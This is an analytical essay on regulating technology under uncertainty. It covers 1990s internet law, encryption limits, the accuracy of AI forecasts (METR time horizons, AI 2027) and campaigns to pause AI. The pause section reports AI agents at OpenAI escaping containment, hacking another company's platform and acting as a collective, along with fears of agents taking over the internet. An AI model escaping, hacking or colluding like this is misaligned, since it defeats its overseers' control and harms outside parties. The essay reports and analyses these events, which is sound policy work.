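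Under Section 230, courts may not treat a website as the publisher or speaker of what others post there. The section also protects sites that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable. It does not cover content a site creates itself, and it leaves federal criminal law and intellectual property law in force. Courts soon read it broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats, but the court held that AOL was not liable even after he had notified it.

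The rest of the act was much stricter. Congress tried early on to protect minors by making it a crime to show them indecent material online, but in June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down most of these provisions as a violation of free speech.

A few days later, on 1 July, the Clinton White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It set out five principles:

- the private sector should lead;
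- governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce;
- where they must act, they should support a predictable, minimal and simple legal environment;
- they should recognise that the internet is unlike telephones or broadcasting;
- the rules should be consistent across borders.

President Clinton told federal agencies to follow these principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). His adviser Ira Magaziner, who led the work, described the framework as a commitment by government not to act, according to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

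Officials admitted how little they knew. They expected rules for particular technologies to be "outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". Electronic payments were changing so fast that it would be hard to make policy "both timely and appropriate", so they preferred to watch individual experiments. They also worried, as Collingridge did about technologies, that rules would be hard to remove once made. They therefore wanted countries to agree quickly not to impose tariffs on the internet, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs".

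The officials forecast that online commerce could reach tens of billions of dollars by 2000, and American online retail sales that year were a little under $30 billion. But their policy did not depend on that forecast, because light rules would have done little harm if online shopping had failed. It depended much more on the belief that companies would deal with problems such as privacy themselves, or that government would step in if they didn't.

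### Home taping and encryption

Congress had been less modest five years earlier. Cassette recordings lose quality each time someone copies them, but Sony's digital audio tape, introduced in 1987, could make perfect copies of copies. Record companies feared that people would stop buying music. Under the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, makers of digital audio recorders had to fit a lock that allowed copies of an original but no copies of those copies. They also had to pay 2% of each machine's price, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8, into a fund for musicians, record labels and music publishers. In return, people could copy music for private use without being sued.

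Digital tape never became popular, and people began copying music on computers, which were exempt from the lock and the levy. By 2015 the fund was empty. Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) blames Congress for failing to research the technology, since technologists already knew that any computer could handle digital sound.

Congress did know this, however. O'Scannlain (1999) quoted a Senate report in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, a case in which record companies tried to stop sales of the Rio, an early MP3 player. The report acknowledged that computers could record music but excluded them because that was not their main purpose. He concluded that Congress seemed to have created the loophole deliberately, and that the Rio fell outside the act because it copied from a computer's hard drive. This suggests that legislators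 understood the technology fairly well but misjudged which machine people would use to record music.

The loophole made the act useless but also limited its damage. A definition that covered computers would have required copy controls and fees on every PC, and might have prevented the portable music players that followed. The record companies were right about the danger, though. Their American revenue fell by more than half between 1999 and 2014, and file sharing was probably one of the main causes.

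Encryption is a similar case. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to scramble telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. The plan depended on government purchases making the chip a standard before other products spread. Because using the chip was voluntary, the plan also depended on criminals choosing phones they knew the police could tap.

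Few people wanted the Clipper chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip checked the data identifying its key with a code only 16 bits long, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could try random values and, in less than an hour, find false data that another chip would accept. The police could not then use their key to decrypt the user's conversation. The administration abandoned the chip within a few years.

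The export limits lasted longer. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, and for most of the 1990s companies could freely export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, and keys of a fixed length become easier to break as computers get faster. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Officials had begun to allow 56-bit keys, but in 1998 campaigners built a machine for under $250,000 that found one in less than three days. The government lifted most of the limits in 2000.

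Vermeer concludes that the limits probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway. There is some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. The limits also left weak "export-grade" options in technical standards, and these options were still causing security flaws long afterwards. The 1997 framework expressed doubt about technical rules elsewhere, but it endorsed encryption products whose keys authorities could recover. The industry group CCIA (1997) praised the framework as visionary but called it "seriously flawed" on this point.

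These failures are weaker evidence against forecasting than they seem. Legislators were right that digital copying would hurt record companies, and the security agencies were right that encryption would spread and make surveillance harder. Both misjudged q, the share of the harm their measure would remove. It was close to zero, because people copying music could use a computer and criminals could use another encryption program. Even perfect confidence in the forecasts would not have justified either measure.

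### Whether light rules explain American success

American companies came to dominate the internet outside China. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that American law was a major cause, because it protected websites from liability and placed few limits on their use of personal data. Some research supports his claim about data. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker (2011) found that online advertisements became about 65% less effective at changing people's intention to buy after European countries restricted user tracking. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) attributed the disappearance of about a third of the apps in Google's store to Europe's 2018 General Data Protection Regulation, and found that the number of new apps fell by half. These studies measure the harm to businesses and their customers, but not what people gained in privacy.

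The effect of Section 230 is harder to measure, because it applied to all American websites at once. It very likely helped sites built on users' posts, since no company could check millions of messages a day for libel. But Amazon, Yahoo and eBay all started before it became law. In 2000 the European Union gave websites weaker legal protection, which a site could lose by ignoring illegal material it knew about. Chinese companies such as Tencent became very large under heavy censorship, although their government also kept out foreign rivals.

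Other explanations for the American lead give government a larger role. The United States had broken up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984, and Greenstein argues that rules forcing local phone companies to carry other firms' traffic were critical to the early internet providers. Online businesses could do without many rules partly because telephone companies were heavily regulated. Greenstein also credits antitrust cases with keeping decision-making dispersed, but Mueller doubts that the Microsoft case had this effect, since Netscape, the browser company Microsoft tried to crush, also had a poor product. Mueller adds that many countries opened their telephone markets in those years, so competition on the phone network can't explain the whole American lead. The United States also had a large market with one main language, strong universities and plenty of venture capital. Light rules probably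 helped, but nobody has shown how much of the lead they explain.

### The costs that appeared later

In 2018 Facebook said that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, might have obtained data on up to 87 million of its users. Most of them had never used the quiz app that collected the data, because the app could also take information about a user's friends. No general federal law limited what data companies could collect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was able to fine Facebook $5 billion largely because the company had broken an earlier settlement.

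Critics also blame light regulation for market concentration. Mazzucato and Gernone argue that Google and Amazon used their control over what people see to charge businesses ever larger fees. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally protected a monopoly in internet search, where it handled about 90% of American queries. The judge applied an antitrust law from 1890, so the delay came more from enforcement than from missing legislation. Competition sometimes returned without government intervention. In 2025 another judge rejected the FTC's monopoly case against Facebook's owner, Meta, partly because TikTok had become a serious rival.

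Harm to children is the most worrying of the harms and the most disputed. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) studied students' mental health as Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. It got worse after Facebook arrived, by about a fifth as much as it does when people lose a job. That is fairly strong evidence that Facebook caused the decline, but it comes from college students rather than children, and from a much simpler Facebook than today's. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being among adolescents. An average effect that small could still include serious harm to a minority.

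Nobody could have written a sensible rule against these harms in 1996, because social media in its current form did not exist. The uncertainty about children lasted for many years after the products became popular, so a government that insisted on clear proof would have had to wait that long to act.

### Whether legislators come back

Waiting to regulate works only if somebody acts once the harm is visible. Officials promised in 1997 to reconsider their privacy policy if self-regulation failed, and warned that children's data might need a law. In 1998 Congress passed a law requiring websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. For everyone else, officials set no deadline and didn't say what would count as failure. In 2000 the FTC found that only 20% of a sample of commercial websites at least partly followed all four of its basic privacy principles, and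 a majority of commissioners asked Congress for legislation. A new chairman dropped the request the following year. By 2025, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law.

Congress did return to internet regulation in limited ways, contrary to the common claim that it never did. In 2018 it removed part of Section 230's protection for sites that facilitate prostitution, and in 2025 it required platforms to take down intimate images posted without consent. Several states passed privacy laws, and the European Union passed major laws on data, online content and market power. But Congress did not revisit the main decisions of the 1990s. By the time the harms were plain, the companies could afford extensive lobbying, and the parties disagreed about whether websites removed too much material or too little.

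Dickinson (2026) argues that early technology laws protect established companies, and that the general tools of the common law, which judges develop case by case, can handle most new problems. The internet fits this view awkwardly because Section 230 is itself an early law written for one technology, and it stopped courts from using some of those tools. Courts have recently allowed some claims despite Section 230. In 2021 an appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. The court allowed the suit because the claim concerned the product's design, not what anyone had posted.

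A writer in Lawfare thinks policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Whether that is true depends partly on how likely they are to act later, which the break-even formula leaves out. Suppose again that a harm has a 15% chance of occurring and would cost 200, and that a rule made now costs 10 and removes half of the harm. A later rule also costs 10 and removes only 40% of the harm, but the government pays for it only if the harm appears.

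| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Act now | 25 |
| Wait, and certainly act if the harm comes | 19.5 |
| Wait, with a 50% chance of acting if it comes | 24.75 |
| Wait, with a 20% chance of acting if it comes | 27.9 |
| Never act | 30 |

With these numbers, waiting is better than acting now as long as the chance of a later response is above about 48%. A government can raise that chance in advance. Congress gave Section 230 no expiry date, so companies that wanted to keep it only had to block a new law. If it had expired after ten years, they would have had to persuade Congress to renew it in 2006, when Facebook was two years old.

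## How accurate forecasts of AI have been

How long a government can wait before acting on AI depends on how fast AI is changing, and forecasters have made enough numerical predictions about this to check their record. They have predicted AI's capability (what a system can do when tested), its spread (how many people and firms use it, and for how much of their work) and its social effects (how it changes jobs, safety and daily life). A forecaster can be right about capability and still be badly wrong about spread or social effects.

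### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, 169 people entered a forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests. They answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's review, covers the first 38 questions whose outcomes became known.

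Four of these were about AI capability. Three concerned scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The other asked when AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Each group gave these probabilities to what then happened:

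| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, so an unlikely event happening is not in itself a forecasting mistake. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all of them would happen. But the outcomes were not independent, because anyone who expected slow progress in AI would have underestimated the chance of each. The results are therefore strong evidence of one large mistake, but much weaker evidence that superforecasters are badly calibrated in general.

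The same people who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

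The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. A government that wants to apply the break-even formula to a catastrophe needs a probability for it, and it cannot find the right one by asking the people who best predicted test scores.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel that regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In an early round, experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4.1%, according to Aigazine. The panel's best-known result was originally reported as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what share of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect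 a quarter of a divided panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

The newest rounds are about topics that matter more to governments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and AI's effect on society by 2040. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* adds questions about catastrophes, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. Many of these questions will take years to resolve, so nobody can yet say how well calibrated the panel is.

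### METR's trend line

The trend that most AI forecasters extend comes from METR, the evaluation group where one organiser of the economists' statement works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group builds it. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then has each AI system try every task several times and fits a curve:

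log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person t minutes. The number α measures the AI's ability, and β measures how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so t = 2^(α/β). If α is 6 and β is 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. The same AI would complete about 75% of half-hour tasks and 29% of two-hour ones.

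METR's time horizon measures how hard a task an AI can complete, not how long it can work unattended. An AI with a one-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in an hour. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that one of the best models then available had reached about 50 minutes. Extending that trend gives roughly six hours by the autumn of 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models had by then reached about a human work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The extrapolation correctly predicted continued exponential growth but underestimated the horizon by a factor of more than six.

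Some people noticed the change early. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By early 2026 the horizon was growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly raise the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It had not slowed by November.

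The exact lengths of the time horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. Understanding AI points out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR considered readings above 16 hours unreliable until it added longer tasks in November 2026. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans and found that horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10%. This is because overstating every human time by 50% would make every horizon 50% too long but leave the doubling time unchanged.

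Equal steps on the chart also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Why a trend can work, and how it breaks

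Nguyen and Fithian also point out that METR's curves don't use release dates. The exponential growth appears only in a plot of the results against time, so the chart doesn't explain the growth. A trend like this can still predict well as long as its causes, such as computing power, money and better training methods, keep growing at their usual rates. But a forecaster who extends the line without knowing the causes has no warning when one of them changes, which was the problem American electricity planners had after 1973.

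*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that an AI system may have a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. If so, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it can complete half the time (log 0.8/log 0.5 ≈ 0.32). In the early data it was about a quarter, which is fairly close. A constant failure rate helps explain why long tasks are harder than short ones, but not why the horizon keeps doubling.

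The trend could slow if companies run short of chips or money, or speed up if AI systems start doing much of the research themselves. Even if its pace holds, governments may not be able to use it to answer the question they care about. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

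### The assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

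METR used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. The central figure was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

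METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers, so outsiders cannot check it. METR's judgement still deserves weight, because METR saw that evidence and took no payment from the company. But a government relying only on the public figures would have good reason to think progress had accelerated and only a rough idea of how much.

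If the estimate is right, AI must be helping researchers a great deal. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that progress depends on both better software and more computing power. If AI doubles the pace of overall progress through software alone, software must be improving two to three times as fast as it would without AI. Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers' work must have increased by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, estimates an increase of about ten times after allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff estimate about twelve times.

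Such reports from staff can be very wrong. In a trial in early 2025, METR (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it made them faster. AI systems have improved greatly since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot with randomly assigned models, in which people using Claude Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot only compared the two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

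Skilled forecasters had again expected less than what happened. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Scoring "AI 2027"

Some forecasters expected more than happened. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might develop after April 2025. In its scenario, a leading company automates its programming and then its research, and has superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. Enough readers missed this distinction that the forecasters added a note to explain it.

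Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also co-wrote AI 2027, so this assessment is hardly independent.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario. Measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. By July, with more data, they put the pace at about 75%. If that pace continued, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress, which the tournament had underestimated, but an error of about a year is small for a forecast this detailed.

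The authors have also changed their forecasts several times:

| When | Change |
|---|---|
| April to November 2025 | Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All of them expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development |

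These dates are for different milestones, so they are not directly comparable, but the swings are still large. A government that planned around Lifland's median at the start of 2026 would have thought it had about nine years. By November, the same group was warning of a decisive change within about a year.

Some of the revisions also came from changes of judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the task length required for automated programming from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. At the doubling time he was using, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

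The scenario was a little too fast on benchmarks, a little too slow on research, and much too fast on everyday work. Using METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is speeding up research five months earlier than the scenario described. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario with AI's performance on work inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time are more than a hundred times shorter than the scenario implies.

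### The case for slow spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, made nearly the opposite forecast the same month in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into a useful product, getting people to adopt it, and reorganising work around it. Each step takes time, and faster invention does little to speed up the others. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. In hospitals and other places where mistakes can do serious harm, safety rules and testing slow adoption further.

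They also noted that although about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it assisted with at most 3.5% of work hours.

METR's latest tests give their view some support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks that require judgement as well as ones a computer can mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the new evaluations designed by AI systems useful. The systems also judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. But they are improving at tasks that require judgement too. METR rated the newest models borderline at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly not good enough.

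Naam's figures look like even stronger support, but they are a poor measure of how much useful work AI does. Extrapolating METR's chart to September 2026 gives a task length of 26.7 hours at 80% success, while the corresponding figures inside OpenAI and Google were about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap is probably real, but its size could depend heavily on whether staff set AI systems impossible tasks, one of several objections Naam discusses. If a fifth of the tasks of every length were impossible, even a perfect AI could not get above 80%, and its measured task length could be tiny.

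Revenue growth, however, suggests that AI is spreading quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Few technologies have sold this fast. But revenue is an imperfect measure of spread, because it can rise quickly when a limited number of software companies use AI intensively.

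Narayanan and Kapoor's view has fit the economy as a whole well, where employment figures have barely moved, but it has fit AI companies badly. These companies can reorganise quickly because their staff know the technology and no regulator has to approve how they write code. It is too early to judge a forecast about decades, but one that allowed for such differences between industries would have been more accurate over the first year and a half.

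### Whether accuracy falls from capability to social effects

Forecasts of how widely AI will spread are likely to be less accurate than forecasts of what it will be able to do, and forecasts of its social effects are likely to be less accurate still. Predicting spread requires being right about capability as well as prices, laws and habits, and predicting social effects also requires being right about how people will respond. If someone is 80% sure that AI will be able to do a job, thinks firms would then have a 50% chance of adopting it within five years, and thinks adoption would have a 40% chance of cutting wages, their estimates imply a 16% chance of all three.

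Most of the capability forecasts were too low, but "AI 2027" was modestly too high. Enthusiasts have often expected AI to spread faster than it did, and tournament forecasters made the same mistake about hydrogen and carbon capture. Official forecasters, however, underestimated the spread of solar power for over a decade. Because the errors vary in direction, a government cannot correct them with a standard adjustment, such as moving every capability forecast earlier and every adoption forecast later.

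Forecasts of social effects are the hardest to score. "AI 2027" predicted that by late 2026 the market for junior software engineers would be in turmoil, while people who could manage teams of AI systems would do very well. It is now late 2026, and economists still disagree about whether payroll records show that the prediction was right or rising job advertisements show that it was wrong. Earlier forecasts of job losses were just as hard to score. People are probably worse at predicting social effects than test scores, but there are too few clear results to show how much worse.

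### What a government can do with a wide range

With a record like this, an honest adviser would give a government a wide range of dates. A range can be too wide to be useful, since anyone can be right by saying that AGI will arrive between next year and 2100. But a forecaster who picks a single date to sound useful encourages the government to plan for only one future.

Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the decision. Suppose advisers put the chance of a serious harm somewhere between 5% and 40%, and the harm would cost 200. The formula K/(qH) gives a break-even probability for each measure:

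| Measure | Cost (K) | Share of harm removed (q) | Break-even probability | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire experts to test AI systems | 0.5 | 10% | 2.5% | Yes, anywhere in the range |
| Require safety tests before release | 10 | 50% | 10% | Depends |
| Ban the product | 70 | 70% | 50% | No, nowhere in the range |

The costs are invented, but the pattern holds generally. The government can decide on the experts and the ban immediately, however much its advisers disagree. A better forecast would be worth paying for only to decide on the safety tests, and only if it could show whether the probability is above or below 10%.

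A range can also help a government decide when to start. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Europe took three years to turn its proposal on gene-edited plants into law. At those rates, three years would bring as much progress as about four or nine years at the old pace. Even the low figure is a reason to start drafting early, and at the high one, a law written around today's systems could be badly out of date when it takes effect.

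Some steering needs little more than a forecast of what AI will be able to do. If AI systems will soon find software flaws that human experts miss, a government should repair its own systems now, whether or not most firms ever adopt AI. The same goes for checking orders of synthetic DNA that could help someone build a dangerous virus. One capable attacker can do enormous damage, so how widely people use AI matters much less. The government still has to judge whether anyone would attempt an attack, but it doesn't need to predict how millions of firms will behave. Training people to test AI systems and protecting the most dangerous systems from theft also depend mainly on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

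Other measures require more forecasting. Planning new power stations for data centres and deciding how many people to retrain both require a forecast of how AI use will spread. Taxing AI that replaces workers requires a forecast of its social effects, including how they differ between products.

Forecasts of AI capabilities have to start from an accurate picture of current models, which governments mostly lack because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If even the company and its evaluator can disagree about what existing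 models have done, an official who has access only to public models could easily be months out of date.

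## Pausing or slowing AI while its harms are unknown

If officials can't tell what the newest models can do, they could stop companies from building stronger ones until somebody can tell. Campaigners have tried to bring about such a pause three times since 2023, each time relying on a different view of where AI is heading. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies also said development should slow, though not stop.

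### From an open letter to a lawsuit

The first appeal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest model, earlier the same month. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on existing systems could continue. The letter also called for the pause to be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) noted, did not explain how anyone would check.

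More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the companies did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that technology executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them.

Signing the letter required very little confidence about AI's trajectory. Signatories only had to believe that nobody could rule out the next model being dangerous, so the letter applied the strict precautionary principle that Thierer attacks. The pause did depend on the assumptions that six months was long enough to write useful rules and that GPT-4 was a sensible threshold.

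The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely. The early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 70,000 people have now signed. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

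This ban could restrict useful AI systems even if nobody can build superintelligence for decades. A company may not know in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, so a regulator would have to stop companies some way short of it. A wider safety margin would rule out more useful systems. The condition for lifting the ban is also demanding. Scientists accumulated evidence on genetically modified crops for decades, and a network of dissenting scientists still objects to them.

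On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from conducting or directing research into such systems on its own (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026). They argue that the companies break California law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). No defendant had filed a response by the next day (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

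The lawsuit relies less on forecasts than the two appeals did, because it starts with harm that has already happened. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI escaped from the systems meant to contain them and hacked another company's platform. According to the complaint, OpenAI took days to notice. As evidence of the larger danger, the complaint mostly quotes the defendants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic has told investors that the harm from an AI catastrophe could be more than the entire insurance industry can cover. These admissions may matter in court, but they are weak evidence of the true probability, because an executive's estimate is still a guess, and even a good record on near-term questions doesn't show whose guess to trust.

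By then, Amodei himself wanted to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the escaped agents had worked together as what he called a fanatically devoted collective (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then agree on limits to the pace of progress with help from democratic governments, and finally seek agreement with authoritarian ones. On 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

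In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei calls stopping AI infeasible and undesirable, and asks instead for a law with speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. This proposal assumes far more about AI's trajectory than the 2023 letter did, because it depends on the current period being unusually dangerous. It would also suit Anthropic in one respect, since a limit on everyone's pace makes it harder for others to overtake the leaders.

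### Whether a pause in 2023 would have been a mistake

In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee cites the 2023 letter as a well-meant measure that would probably have been a bad idea. He doesn't give his reasons, but they are easy to infer. Companies have since built many models far more powerful than GPT-4, and none has caused a catastrophe. As far as anyone can tell, a pause would have prevented nothing, and it would have delayed useful tools by six months.

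The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that AI is safe. Suppose that in 2023 there was a 20% chance that AI systems were dangerous, and that dangerous systems would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After three years without a disaster, the chance that they are dangerous is still about 15%. If the danger grows with capability, the absence of a disaster from weaker systems is even weaker evidence that stronger ones are safe.

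Amodei gives a better reason for thinking the pause would have achieved little. He doubts that anyone could have made good use of the extra time, because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of serious deception. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate, and he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. On this view, McAfee is right about 2023, but that is little evidence about whether a slowdown in 2026 would help.

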